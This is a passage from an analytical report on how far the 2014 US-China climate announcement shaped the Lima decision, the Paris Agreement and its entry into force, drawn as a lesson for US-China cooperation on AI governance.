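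Some American institutions see a coalition of other states mainly as a fallback. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that the United States turn to Britain and Japan if cooperation with China is impossible. The Center for American Progress suggests that if Washington and Beijing will not engage, other countries, companies and civil society should keep attention on the issue, as scientists and climate campaigners did when major governments were indifferent or hostile. Middle-sized powers might also gain some influence. According to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*, countries that develop their own AI would have more leverage over both Washington and Beijing, even if they still relied on foreign technology.

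### The questions that divide them

Five questions account for most of the disagreement:

1. Did the 2014 announcement cause the Paris Agreement, or would most countries have signed something similar anyway? The case for copying it in AI is much weaker if the agreement was already on its way.
2. Do agreements between two powers often grow into wider ones? Climate could be an exception, and the Cold War cases that Werbach and Friedman cite would then have to carry the argument.
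3. How do security stakes change the incentives? McGuire expects the fear of falling behind to prevent restraint, while Andrade and the Center for American Progress think a danger to both countries can be reason enough for it.
4. Is there an AI process for the two countries to unlock? In 2014 they could direct their efforts at an established convention with nearly universal membership and a deadline in Paris, whereas AI has a collection of summits, declarations and competing organisations.
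5. Do such deals last? An understanding that ends with a change of president, or with a crisis over Taiwan, may not survive long enough for other countries to build on it.

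## What the announcement changed in the climate negotiations

Many of the ways the 2014 announcement might have helped can be checked against the draft decisions, dated pledges and official emissions tallies from the thirteen months between it and the Paris Agreement. Some effects are clear in the documents, such as a phrase from the announcement that reappears in the treaty. The evidence for others comes mainly from observers and from the two governments, which had strong reasons to praise their own work.

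### The excuse of the other country's inaction

*The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* (2016), an article from the American climate policy group C2ES, says the two governments had for years each cited the other's inaction as a reason to do less. *The Path to Paris* (2021), from China-US Focus, says Beijing wanted rich countries to move first and Washington wanted similar pledges from large developing countries, so both could keep waiting.

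Parallel targets had not been enough to end the stand-off. Seligsohn (2016), in *Trump's victory may force climate leadership role onto China*, recalls that the two countries announced emissions targets one day apart, a few weeks before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Their delegations still had a series of angry public exchanges there. Obama could not get his climate bill through Congress, and the Chinese negotiators had little freedom to depart from a position that the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved in advance. The 2014 announcement went further because the presidents made it together and it contained agreed language on how a treaty should treat rich and poor countries.

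Each government also had better evidence by 2014 that the other would act. Seligsohn notes that China had made visible progress on energy efficiency under its 2006–2010 five-year plan, which convinced at least well-informed people that it could keep its promises. The United States was the larger worry because of its record on Kyoto, but Obama persuaded Xi that he was committed to the Clean Power Plan. His administration finished the rules in August 2015 and raised the planned cut in power-sector emissions from the draft's 30% to 32%.

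The announcement did not win over Obama's opponents at home. China-US Focus reports that in 2015 he had to overrule resolutions in Congress that would have cancelled the plan. Losing the excuse that the other country was not acting therefore seems to have mattered more between the two governments than in American politics, where critics of the deal argued that China had promised too little.

### The wording on differentiation

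Negotiators use "differentiation" to mean how far the duties of rich and poor countries should differ. The announcement repeated the old principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which loosened the principle's tie to the 1992 lists.

The next COP opened in Lima on 1 December 2014, nineteen days after the announcement. Countries disagreed over differentiation from the start. The Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a bloc that includes China, wanted duties to keep following the convention's two lists, while the United States wanted them to vary with national circumstances. The conference was due to end on Friday 12 December, but the LMDC and many other developing countries rejected the draft decision from the officials chairing the talks. *‘Common but differentiated responsibilities’ principle restored in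 COP 20 decision* (Raman and Bose, 2014) reports that leaving this principle out of the early drafts was a "red-line" for the bloc. Peru's environment minister, Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, then consulted the negotiating groups, and the conference adopted a compromise early on Sunday 14 December.

The third paragraph of the decision repeats the sentence from the announcement with only small changes (UNFCCC, 2014). Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, calls the wording a "near-verbatim citation" in its *Summary report, 1–14 December 2014* (2014). Almost the whole sentence matches, so coincidence is very unlikely. The United States had already been arguing for similar language, and the announcement showed that China could accept it.

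Each camp then described the compromise as a success. Malaysia, speaking for the LMDC, told the closing session that the principle had been "restored" to its rightful place. It relied on the new paragraph and a line in the preamble that kept the talks under the convention and its principles. At the closing press conference, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who was to preside in Paris, called the same wording "dramatic, new and very useful" because it moved the talks beyond a simple division between developed and developing countries (Climate Home News, 2014). Earth Negotiations Bulletin leaned towards Fabius's reading. It described the six words as open to subjective interpretation and reported that some people in Lima wondered whether they weakened the link to historical emissions. The ambiguity was useful because governments that disagreed about the lists could defend the same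 sentence at home.

Obama and Xi used the phrase again in September 2015, and in December it entered UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2015). Article 2.2 applies it to the whole agreement, adding a reference to equity and changing "in light of" to "in the light of". Article 2.2 alone might have left the phrase as a general principle, but Article 4.3 also applies it to each country's five-yearly pledge, which is to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and its own responsibilities and capabilities in the light of national circumstances.

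The 2014 announcement had already shown how countries could take on different kinds of targets, since the United States and China each set one but only the American target was an absolute cut in emissions. Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement makes much the same division. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute, economy-wide cuts, while developing countries should keep increasing their efforts and are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time. The article keeps the two categories but does not refer to the lists of countries in the 1992 climate convention.

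Governments used this freedom when they wrote their pledges in 2015. The Lima decision suggested that each explain why its contribution was fair and ambitious "in light of its national circumstances". Singapore cited its small area and limited access to renewable energy, and South Korea cited its large manufacturing sector. Brazil, though not on the list of industrialised countries, chose an absolute cut in emissions, to 37% below their 2005 level by 2025. Armenia set a ceiling on its total emissions from 2015 to 2050, based on an equal allowance per person. The Lima decision also set no minimum for the information a pledge had to contain, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that this would make the pledges hard to compare or add up.

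### The sequence of pledges

The European Union announced its target before the United States and China did. According to UNFCCC's *EU Agrees 40% Greenhouse Gas Cut by 2030* (2014), European leaders endorsed a binding cut of at least 40% from 1990 levels on 24 October 2014, nineteen days before the announcement in Beijing. In the same conclusions, the European Council (2014) called on all countries to bring forward ambitious targets well before the Paris conference, so the request Obama and Xi later made to other governments was not new.

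The American and Chinese targets covered much more of the world's greenhouse gas emissions than the EU's target did. China Daily put the EU's share of emissions at 11%, the American share at 16% and the Chinese share at 29%. On those figures, the three targets together covered 56% of the world's emissions, and the announcement accounted for 45 points of that. It also brought in the first large developing country.

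Countries still had to submit their pledges formally to the UN, and the Lima conference invited submissions by the end of March 2015 from those that were ready. Climate Home News' *Paris tracker* (2015) lists six submissions by that date. Switzerland was first, on 27 February, followed by the EU, Norway and Mexico, then the United States and Russia on 31 March. Carbon Brief's *Paris 2015* (2015) lists the same six, with dates that differ by a few days for the EU and Mexico.

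The count had reached sixteen by 30 June, when China, South Korea, Iceland and Serbia all submitted. China submitted three months after the date that it and the United States had recommended to others, although its main target had been public since November. Its submission added to the announcement a promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 60–65% from the 2005 level by 2030.

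Climate Home News had recorded only 28 submissions by the end of August, but UNFCCC's *Synthesis report on the aggregate effect of the intended nationally determined contributions* (2015) counts 119 submissions from 147 parties by 1 October. There were more parties than submissions because the EU submitted one pledge for itself and its 28 member states. A UNFCCC summary (2015) estimates that these parties made up 75% of the convention's members and produced about 86% of the world's emissions in 2010.

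Malaysia, Jamaica and Tuvalu submitted their climate pledges on 27 November, just before the conference opened, bringing the total to 180 of 195 countries, according to Carbon Pulse's *INDCs sneak in ahead of start to Paris summit* (2015). A few more followed over the weekend. Obama and Xi later put the total at "some 186" by the opening.

These dates only modestly support the idea that the announcement set off a wave of pledges. About ninety of the 119 submissions arrived in September or on 1 October, the cut-off for inclusion in the UN's report on their combined effect, so most governments seem to have worked to the UN's timetable. The announcement could still have persuaded some to start preparing earlier or to aim higher, but the submission dates would not show that.

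The content of a few pledges is more suggestive of American and Chinese influence. Australia offered to cut emissions by 26–28% from the 2005 level, the same range as the American target, but by 2030 instead of 2025. Singapore said it intended its emissions to peak "around 2030", the same loose date that China had insisted on. The similarities may be accidental, but they are also what one would expect if other governments used the American and Chinese targets as reference points when looking for one they could defend.

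### China's allies and the pressure on India

For most of 2014, China negotiated privately with the United States on questions that developing countries usually argue as a group. In that sense the announcement separated China from its usual allies, but only briefly. At Lima, China was again part of three overlapping groups that defended the old principle of differentiation. Bolivia spoke for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Malaysia spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), and South Africa for the four large emerging economies of Brazil, South Africa, India and China.

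The LMDC also won points against the wishes of the United States. Washington wanted governments to consult one another about their pledges before Paris, and the EU and small island states wanted a stronger review. The LMDC strongly opposed any review of its members' contributions. The conference asked the UN secretariat only to publish the pledges and write a report on their combined effect. Malaysia told the closing session with satisfaction that advance assessment had "been largely done away with", and appealed to the developing countries to "come home together". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, too little time had passed since the announcement for it to produce major changes in negotiating positions.

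China's return to the bloc may nonetheless have made the compromise easier. The LMDC could not accept a decision without common but differentiated responsibilities, and the United States wanted to loosen the principle's link to the 1992 lists. The sentence from the announcement met both demands, and one of the bloc's most powerful members had already agreed to it. In their account of the Lima decision, Raman and Bose note the identical wording and China's membership. They do not claim that China persuaded the others, so its part in the compromise remains a reasonable inference.

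There is a similar argument that the announcement put pressure on India. American opponents of Kyoto had named China and India together as the large economies that the treaty exempted. After China named a peak year, India was the largest developing country without one and could less easily deflect pressure by pointing to China. But India did not seem to be in a hurry to follow. At the end of the Lima conference, its environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, welcomed what he called a consensus on differentiation and on the continuity of the convention, which was already India's position.

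India then submitted its pledge on 1 October 2015, the last day for inclusion in the UN report. It promised to cut emissions per unit of output by 33–35% from the 2005 level by 2030 and to get 40% of its electricity capacity from non-fossil sources. It estimated the cost at $2.5 trillion and set no date for its emissions to peak. If the announcement did increase the pressure on India, the result was a serious pledge of the kind China had favoured before 2014 rather than a copy of China's 2014 pledge. India was also talking to the United States separately, and the two countries had announced wider climate cooperation, including work on HFCs, before the Lima conference.

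### The joint statement of September 2015

During Xi's state visit to Washington, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (Obama and Xi, 2015), issued on 25 September 2015, set out what the two presidents wanted from the Paris conference about two months later. In 2014 they had addressed this subject only in general terms. The new statement dealt with several of the disputes that had held up the Lima conference.

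On differentiation, they repeated the formula and added that the agreement should reflect differences between countries "in relevant elements" and "in an appropriate manner". The treaty could therefore distinguish between rich and poor countries more sharply in some parts than in others. Their duties might differ clearly on finance, for example, but be nearly the same on reporting. The White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), a fact sheet from the same day, presented this as "new progress".

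Reporting had been another difficult subject, because developing countries had long expected lighter obligations. The presidents supported an "enhanced transparency system" in which countries would report on their actions and undergo review, with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". This wording made flexibility depend on need, so a developing country with a capable government could not claim it automatically. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement grants flexibility in nearly identical terms.

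The statement also shows a change in China's position on aid for poorer countries. At Lima the LMDC had opposed the phrase "parties in a position to do so" in passages about this aid, because it implied that some developing countries should pay as well. Nine months later, Xi joined Obama in urging rich countries to continue their support and in encouraging such support "by other countries willing to do so". Article 9 of the treaty likewise obliges developed countries to provide support and makes it voluntary for the rest.

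The United States reaffirmed a pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects in developing countries, which had collected $10.2 billion in pledges by the end of the Lima conference. China announced 20 billion yuan, about $3.1 billion, for a separate South–South Climate Cooperation Fund. The White House described this as by far China's largest commitment to climate finance so far. China would control its own fund and give the money as one developing country helping others, so it could contribute as much as the United States without accepting a rich country's obligations.

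Much of the rest concerned domestic policy. China planned to start a national emissions trading system in 2017, covering power generation, steel, cement and other industries, and to give cleaner power stations priority on the grid. Both countries would bring in new fuel standards for heavy vehicles in 2019. China also agreed to work towards strictly controlling public investment in highly polluting projects at home and abroad. From these plans, both governments and outside observers could see how each country meant to reach its 2014 target.

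The statement and the treaty have much in common, including a call for countries to draw up mid-century climate strategies. But these similarities are weaker evidence of influence than the phrase in the Lima decision. By September 2015, delegates from many countries had been working for months on draft language about transparency and finance, so Obama and Xi may sometimes have been endorsing a compromise that was already taking shape. Even then, their joint support showed other delegations where the two largest emitters could agree.

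### The last days in Paris

The two governments continued to coordinate at the conference itself. According to Seligsohn, Obama and Xi both came to the opening and made a point of showing they intended to cooperate. They also let it be known that their delegations could consult them during the difficult final hours of the talks. Seligsohn calls this very unusual for China, with its strict protocol.

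The arrangement addressed one cause of the quarrel in Copenhagen, the Chinese negotiators' rigid instructions. With Xi available, the delegation could ask for permission to make an unplanned concession. China-US Focus similarly says that, throughout the period, leaders at summits sometimes made commitments beyond what their diplomats had been prepared to offer.

Seligsohn does not identify a clause that the delegations settled between them, or a dispute that a call to either president resolved. Obama and Xi (2016) claim in *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* that their countries "played a critical role in crafting" the agreement, also without giving an example. Seligsohn believes an agreement would have been impossible without the shared commitment of the largest players, but also credits the French presidency, the UN secretariat and the work of many other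 countries. The two delegations did not agree on everything. According to China-US Focus, each side had tried to pressure the other by building its own alliance of countries.

### Bringing the agreement into force

The conference adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, but adoption did not make it binding. Each country had to approve it through its own procedures and then deposit a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. Under Article 21, the agreement would take effect thirty days after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. The contribution of the United States and China to meeting these thresholds can be calculated.

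For this purpose, negotiators used a fixed list of emissions, published as the UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015). On that list, China accounts for 20.09% of the world total and the United States for 17.89%. Together they account for 37.98%, or 69% of the 55 percentage points required, and all other countries account for 62.02%.

The agreement could in theory have taken effect without the United States and China, but only if countries producing almost 89% of the remaining emissions had joined (55 divided by 62.02). If Russia, with 7.53%, had also stayed out, the rest of the world would have totalled 54.49% and missed the 55% threshold. With both the United States and China in, the others needed to supply just 17.02 percentage points, or about 27% of the remaining emissions.

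The list probably understates China's share of emissions. It uses the latest figures each country had reported to the UN, which were from 2005 for China and 2013 for the United States. China's emissions had grown greatly between those years, which helps explain why China Daily's figure of 29% is so much higher. The UN warned that the total was not an accurate estimate of global emissions and that people should use it only for Article 21.

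In their joint statement of 31 March 2016, Obama and Xi promised to sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April, the first day it was open for signature, and to join it as early as possible that year. They encouraged other countries to do the same. On 3 September, they met in Hangzhou before a summit of the G20 group of large economies and gave Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, the documents by which their countries joined the agreement. In a joint text issued that day, which the White House published as *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), they again called on all other parties to join and said they expected the agreement to take effect before the end of the year.

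After the ceremony, 26 countries accounting for 39.06% of emissions had joined the Paris Agreement, according to World Resources Institute's *US and China Join Paris Agreement* (2016). The 24 countries that had joined earlier therefore accounted for only about one percentage point.

| Stage in 2016 | Parties | Share of listed emissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the Hangzhou ceremony | 24 | 1.08% |
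| After the United States and China joined, 3 September | 26 | 39.06% |
| After India joined, early October | 62 | 51.89% |
| After the EU, Canada and others joined, 5 October | 74 | 58.82% |

The two countries did little to meet the first condition, since they counted as only two of the 55 parties required. A UN event on 21 September brought the total to 60 by the end of the day, according to Bioenergy International (2016), which met the condition. India, with 4.10% of global emissions, joined at the start of October. CleanTechnica's *Paris Agreement Ratified Early* (2016) reported that the agreement was then 3.11 percentage points short of the emissions threshold.

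The rest of the required share of emissions came on 5 October, when the EU deposited its ratification document along with seven of its member states, including Germany and France. Canada, Bolivia and Nepal joined the same day, as listed in the United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016). The total that day would have been 54.72% without India, just under the 55% threshold, and 20.84% without the United States and China.

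The World Resources Institute had calculated that if countries met both conditions by 7 October 2016, the Paris Agreement's members could hold their first formal meeting at that November's COP in Morocco instead of waiting another year. Countries met the conditions on 5 October, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption, compared with seven years for the Kyoto Protocol.

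## How much of the Paris Agreement the announcement explains

Governments copied a phrase from the 2014 announcement into the Paris Agreement, and the United States and China later helped bring the treaty into force. These facts don't show that the treaty depended on the announcement, because governments might have reached a similar agreement without it, perhaps later or with different wording.

Todd Stern, the former American climate envoy, makes the strongest claim for the announcement. In *Cooler Relations (II)*, the second half of a NewsChina interview he gave a decade later, he called it "the single most important event" in pushing the Paris Agreement forward. His reasons mostly concern morale. Countries had been trying since 1995 to add something concrete to the 1992 convention, and after several disappointments many doubted that Paris would work. The talks had been secret, so the leaders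 of the largest developed and developing countries stunned everyone when they appeared together with targets. Other governments then became confident that a deal was possible, and more than 180 had put forward targets by the time they arrived in Paris.

Stern negotiated the announcement and is a friend of his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, so he is hardly neutral, though he knew the talks better than most. The number of pledges is weaker evidence than he implies, because most governments submitted theirs just before the UN's cut-off date. His point about confidence is plausible but hard to check. The two governments claimed less at the time. In the text they issued at Hangzhou in September 2016, published by the White House, they called their leadership "a major contributor" to the agreement, referring to everything since the Sunnylands meeting of 2013, not only the 2014 announcement.

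### A treaty designed to avoid the Senate

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit makes the fullest scholarly argument for the importance of US–China cooperation. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019), she asks why countries accepted pledge and review in 2015 when many of them had rejected it at Copenhagen in 2009.

Milkoreit begins with the American president's position at home, using Robert Putnam's idea of a two-level game. A leader who negotiates abroad has to satisfy both foreign governments (Level I) and domestic players (Level II). A deal that satisfies only the foreign governments can fail at home, which Putnam called "involuntary defection".

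The most important domestic player was the Senate, which can block any treaty that creates new legal duties for the United States. Before Kyoto, it had unanimously passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which warned against exempting developing countries. The resolution had no legal force, but Milkoreit argues that it still reflected the mood in Congress twenty years later.

Despite the Senate's opposition, Bill Clinton's negotiators accepted a Kyoto target of 7% below 1990 levels. Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate because it was certain to lose. George W. Bush sided with the Senate and abandoned Kyoto. Barack Obama looked for an agreement he could join on his own authority, which lawyers call an executive agreement. He could use one only if the new duties were procedural, repeated what the Senate had approved in the 1992 convention, or fitted existing American law. This ruled out binding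 emissions targets and binding payments to poorer countries.

Pledge and review met these conditions. It also answered the complaint about China, since every country's target would have the same non-binding status. But Obama then needed nearly 200 governments at the UN to accept a treaty built around the objections of American senators. Following Putnam, Milkoreit adds that those objections gave American diplomats some leverage, because the diplomats could credibly say that the United States could not agree to anything stronger.

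### Why a declining and a rising power could cooperate

To explain China's part, Milkoreit uses a theory about public goods. A stable climate benefits every country, including those that do nothing to protect it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Some scholars argue that such problems get solved only when a single dominant power, or hegemon, is willing to do much of the work. No country emits enough to play that role for the climate. In 1985 Duncan Snidal showed that a small group could take the hegemon's place. He used *k* for the smallest number of countries whose joint effort makes cooperation worthwhile for each of them, even if nobody else contributes. If *k* is small, collective action may be possible however many other states there are.

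A country's weight in a climate k-group depends on its emissions, the size of its economy and its willingness to act. Milkoreit uses 55% of world emissions as a rough threshold for a k-group. This figure comes from the Kyoto Protocol's rules on entry into force, and Milkoreit does not show that cooperation becomes worthwhile at that level. By Milkoreit's figures, China produced 25% of world emissions in 2015, the United States 13%, the European Union 10% and India 7%, a total of 55%. China and the United States together produced only 38%, so they were the core of a k-group but still needed partners.

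Snidal argued that cooperation can increase as a rising power catches up, if the leading power is declining only in relative terms, whereas many scholars would have expected the United States and China to cooperate less. Between 1997 and 2015 the American share of world output fell from 28% to 25%, but the American economy grew from $11 trillion to $18 trillion. The United States therefore still had a great deal to gain from a stable climate, and could now share the cost with China. China had a reason to secure an American contribution while the United States could still afford a large one. Each further member would lower the burden on the rest, as long as all of them kept their promises.

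The theory explains why a joint approach was possible, but it explains the timing less well. China was already the largest emitter at the time of the 2009 Copenhagen talks, and economic weight shifts slowly, so the two countries already had most of these incentives. Something else must explain why they failed in Copenhagen and succeeded in Paris.

### The night deal in Copenhagen

As the Copenhagen climate conference was failing in December 2009, Obama met privately with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China (the BASIC countries). They agreed on the twelve-paragraph text that became the Copenhagen Accord. Under the accord, countries would make voluntary pledges and accept some form of review, but none would take on a legally binding target. Several countries objected when the five governments brought the text to the full conference.

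Milkoreit groups the objections to the accord under fairness, effectiveness and procedure. Developing countries had long expected rich countries to act first and accept stricter duties, but the accord bound nobody. Many delegates doubted that voluntary promises would reduce emissions. They had particular reason to doubt American promises, because the United States had helped write the Kyoto Protocol and then left it, and Obama had few climate policies to show. They also resented being handed a text that five governments had written in secret. Ian Fry, the delegate for the Pacific island state of Tuvalu, was furious at a framework that he and others considered unequal and ineffective.

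By 2015 the Obama administration had worked on each of these weaknesses. It had won China's public support for pledge and review through the 2014 announcement. It had spent several years developing monitoring and reporting rules so that other countries could check whether promises led to action. An American and a Chinese negotiator jointly led the working group on these rules before Paris. The administration had also tightened vehicle standards and proposed the Clean Power Plan, while cheap natural gas was replacing coal and lowering American emissions. Milkoreit concludes that after November 2014 a treaty that contradicted the wishes of the two largest emitters was "hardly conceivable", and that without China's support for pledge and review there would have been no Paris Agreement.

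The comparison with 2009 is useful, but it also suggests that an understanding between great powers is not enough. That year the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the basic design. They were a larger group of major emitters than the two countries behind the 2014 announcement, and other countries still refused to follow.

The Copenhagen Accord and the Paris Agreement also differed more than the comparison suggests. Biedenkopf points out in *Transatlantic Climate Diplomacy* that the accord kept the division between developed and developing countries. The Paris Agreement softened it, partly with wording from the 2014 announcement. The accord also lacked the Paris Agreement's procedure for strengthening pledges over time. So the countries that objected in 2009 were offered a different deal in 2015.

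The parties changed their minds before 2015. Milkoreit notes that they expanded most of the Copenhagen Accord's provisions and formally adopted them at Cancún in 2010, only a year after Copenhagen. Voluntary pledges had been part of the UN process for more than three years by the time Stern telephoned Xie to propose a joint announcement.

### Where the treaty's main provisions came from

In *Rethinking leadership*, Robyn Eckersley, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, followed the parties' written submissions from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the treaty's provisions on national pledges. Eckersley also attended four of the conferences, including Durban and Paris. The study counts a country as a leader only if it had more influence on the text than others, worked for a result that everyone could share, and won other countries' consent without coercion.

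The Paris Agreement includes several proposals that the United States made well before the announcement. In a 2013 submission, the United States proposed that countries "define their own mitigation contributions", taking account of their national circumstances and capacity. It reasoned that governments would be more likely to join if they had written their own targets, and that ambition could grow later. A second submission, made before that year's Warsaw conference, described a short treaty with both binding and non-binding parts, and with the national targets outside the treaty text. The EU had wanted legally binding targets that scientists and other governments would examine in advance, but by the end of the Warsaw conference it was clear that too few countries supported this.

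China made most of its submissions through the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the bloc that defended the old division between rich and poor countries. In 2013, in one of the few submissions it made alone, China called that division "the very foundation" of the convention and warned that any attempt to reclassify countries would only cause delay. The Paris Agreement leaves out the convention's lists of countries, so China lost on this important point. It did secure the clauses under which developed countries take the lead in cutting emissions and have a duty to provide finance.

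Eckersley concludes that the United States led throughout the period, while China was mostly a "defensive co-operator". China wanted an agreement and worked within the UN process, but spent most of its effort protecting its own freedom of action and its solidarity with other developing countries. The exceptions were the joint statements of 2014 and 2015, China's climate finance, and the last days in Paris, when its negotiators helped the Americans and the French to broker compromises. This is surprising because Eckersley also finds that China's domestic climate policy was stronger than America's. Part of the explanation is that Chinese negotiators had less freedom to depart from their instructions, and China did not see leading the world as its role.

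Biedenkopf sees a larger change in China's position. In 2013 China opposed any reclassification of countries, but in 2014, on this account, it accepted that the same treaty should apply to everyone and argued only that the treaty's demands should vary by country. Eckersley's account suggests that China later retreated from much of this. At Lima it sided with its bloc again, and its formal pledge of 2015 still defended a sharp distinction between developed and developing countries, including on how binding their duties should be. China may have been more flexible with the Americans than it was in public with its allies. If so, other governments could see from the announcement where China would eventually settle, even while its delegates were arguing for something else.

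Eckersley calls US–China cooperation crucial to the treaty's success and credits the 2014 announcement with a badly needed rapprochement on differentiation. But Eckersley also draws a contrast with Copenhagen that limits how much the announcement can explain. The 2009 deal tried to settle the terms for everybody, whereas in 2014 the two countries stated only what they would do themselves and promised to support a treaty. They could leave the treaty's design alone because governments had already accepted self-set pledges in principle at Warsaw.

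### Whom delegates saw as leaders

Parker and Karlsson (2017) offer another check, using surveys of people at eight UN climate summits between 2008 and 2015. The surveys produced 3,661 completed questionnaires, or about 460 per summit. About 42% came from members of national delegations and the rest from observers such as campaigners, researchers and journalists. Respondents answered an open question about which countries, groups or organisations had a leading role in the negotiations, and they could name as many as they liked.

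The table gives the percentage of all respondents who named each of the three leaders most often named. The figure for national delegates alone is in brackets.

| Summit | United States | China | EU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poznań 2008 | 27 (19) | 47 (50) | 62 (58) |
| Copenhagen 2009 | 53 (47) | 48 (50) | 46 (42) |
| Cancún 2010 | 50 (48) | 52 (51) | 45 (50) |
| Durban 2011 | 42 (37) | 50 (46) | 50 (51) |
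| Doha 2012 | 39 (31) | 48 (49) | 51 (54) |
| Warsaw 2013 | 42 (38) | 44 (46) | 48 (49) |
| Lima 2014 | 52 (46) | 48 (44) | 48 (51) |
| Paris 2015 | 59 (48) | 54 (46) | 41 (36) |

Recognition of the United States as a leader rose by ten points between Warsaw and Lima, which opened less than three weeks after the announcement. Parker and Karlsson note that at Lima it replaced the EU as the most recognised leader, and it kept that position in Paris. The timing fits Stern's account, but the Clean Power Plan, proposed five months before the announcement, could also explain the rise, and the survey results don't show which of the two was responsible.

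China's figures fit his argument less well. The share of all respondents who called China a leader rose from 44% at Warsaw to 54% in Paris, but the whole increase came from observers. Among delegates, who did the negotiating, the share slipped from 46% to 44% at Lima and returned to 46% in Paris. If the announcement changed delegates' minds about China, they still did not call it a leader more often. At Lima, they named the EU more often than either China or the United States.

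The researchers could not survey a random sample at a crowded conference, so they filled quotas of delegates and observers. Respondents may also have understood "a leading role" differently, and they could name a country as a leader without having gained confidence from something it did. But no country or group was consistently named by more than half of respondents. Parker and Karlsson describe a "fragmented leadership landscape", which fits poorly with the idea that the US and China decided and everyone else followed.

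### Other explanations of Paris

At Durban in 2011, three years before the announcement, UN members committed to reach a universal climate agreement by 2015, and the EU agreed to a second round of Kyoto targets in return. Tufts Now's *Behind the Scenes at the Paris Climate Conference* (2016) traces the Paris negotiations to that commitment. Obama and Xi also took their 2014 wording on the treaty's legal force from the Durban mandate, so the announcement followed the UN process on the treaty's legal form and on which countries it would cover.

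IDDRI's *The Paris Agreement*, an assessment by a French policy institute, likewise describes the treaty as the end of a shift that took several years. The Warsaw decision on self-set pledges was an important part of that shift. After that decision, the United States and China would have had to publish some kind of target before Paris even if they had never coordinated.

The French government's management of the conference also mattered, particularly after the disorder at Copenhagen. Norway's lead negotiator, Aslak Brun, gives an insider's account in a collection edited by Hovi and Skodvin (2016), *Climate Governance and the Paris Agreement*. Laurent Fabius, who presided, asked about a dozen ministers to help settle the hardest political questions in the final week. They usually worked in pairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Norway's environment minister, Tine Sundtoft,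 worked with James Fletcher of Saint Lucia on how countries would strengthen their efforts over time. Brun credits the French with running an open process and giving it clear direction, helped by private talks. Only Nicaragua objected when the conference adopted the agreement.

Good conference management can rescue an agreement that governments are willing to sign, but it explains little of the agreement's content. Milkoreit makes this point about the French, who as conference president had to stay neutral between competing proposals. Brun's *Conference Diplomacy* gives part of the credit to the agreement's design, arguing that letting countries set their own targets increased participation and made agreement easier. On that view, much of what the French needed had been in place since Warsaw.

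The EU and a large group of vulnerable countries were responsible for some of the treaty's more ambitious parts. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, started the High Ambition Coalition in spring 2015 with the EU's support. By Eckersley's count, it joined the EU's 28 members with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The coalition's best-known demand was a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, which had not been in the original proposals of the United States, China or even the EU. The United States joined about a week into the conference. Brazil followed, splitting the BASIC group, which Biedenkopf says changed the dynamics of the talks. Parker and Karlsson say the coalition also helped secure a five-year cycle for reviewing and updating pledges, when some countries wanted ten years.

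China was slow to support this campaign. Isabel Hilton, a journalist who was at the conference, wrote in its last days that China had sometimes privately joined Saudi Arabia in opposing the 1.5°C aim, and that delegates were worried about its inflexibility. The Chinese campaigner Li Shuo replied in the same ChinaFile discussion that this might be an oversimplification, since countries' positions ranged from active objection to silent consent. Li thought the two US–China statements had made a particularly strong contribution on differentiation. Both may be right, because Li was talking about differentiation and Hilton about the temperature goal, on which smaller countries pulled the two largest emitters along.

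Biedenkopf suggests that the United States and the EU divided the work without planning to, each doing what it was best placed to do. The United States worked mainly on China and other large emerging economies, while the EU worked mainly on poor and vulnerable countries. The EU also had talks and a joint statement with China, but Biedenkopf thinks these mattered less than the American ones.

Changes in the energy business made all of this easier. Milkoreit points to the rapid fall in the cost of solar and wind power, which created companies that lobbied for climate policy and made cutting emissions look less like a sacrifice. China also had its own reasons to act. Besides the smog that Xie had mentioned, Schreurs (2016), in *The Paris Climate Agreement and the Three Largest Emitters*, lists growing dependence on imported energy and the hope of exporting green technology. By 2012 emissions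 per person in China were also almost as high as in the EU, at 7.1 tonnes against 7.4, so it was harder to argue that China was a special case. Schreurs considers these domestic factors more important than foreign pressure, but also credits the announcement with helping to break a long deadlock.

Public opinion in China may not have been an obstacle to acting alone either. Hovi and Skodvin summarise a survey experiment in which Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found strong support among Chinese citizens for climate policies that did not depend on other countries doing the same. If the leadership was also willing to act alone, it could have announced a peak in emissions without the United States announcing a target too.

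The explanation that relies least on diplomacy appears in the Australian magazine Inside Story, which gives civil society the main credit. It argues that a broad coalition of groups worked for five years to make governments do something none of them wanted to do. The coalition's work helps explain why governments felt pressure to agree, but it does not easily explain the details of the text.

### What was settled before November 2014

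Putting the treaty's main features in chronological order gives a rough test of the competing claims. The announcement cannot have caused a decision that governments had already made, although it could have made them less likely to reopen it.

| Feature of the Paris Agreement | When governments settled it | Before or after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges with some form of review | Copenhagen 2009, formally adopted at Cancún 2010 | Before |
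| One agreement for all countries, due in 2015 | Durban 2011 | Before |
| Targets that each country sets for itself | Warsaw 2013 | Before |
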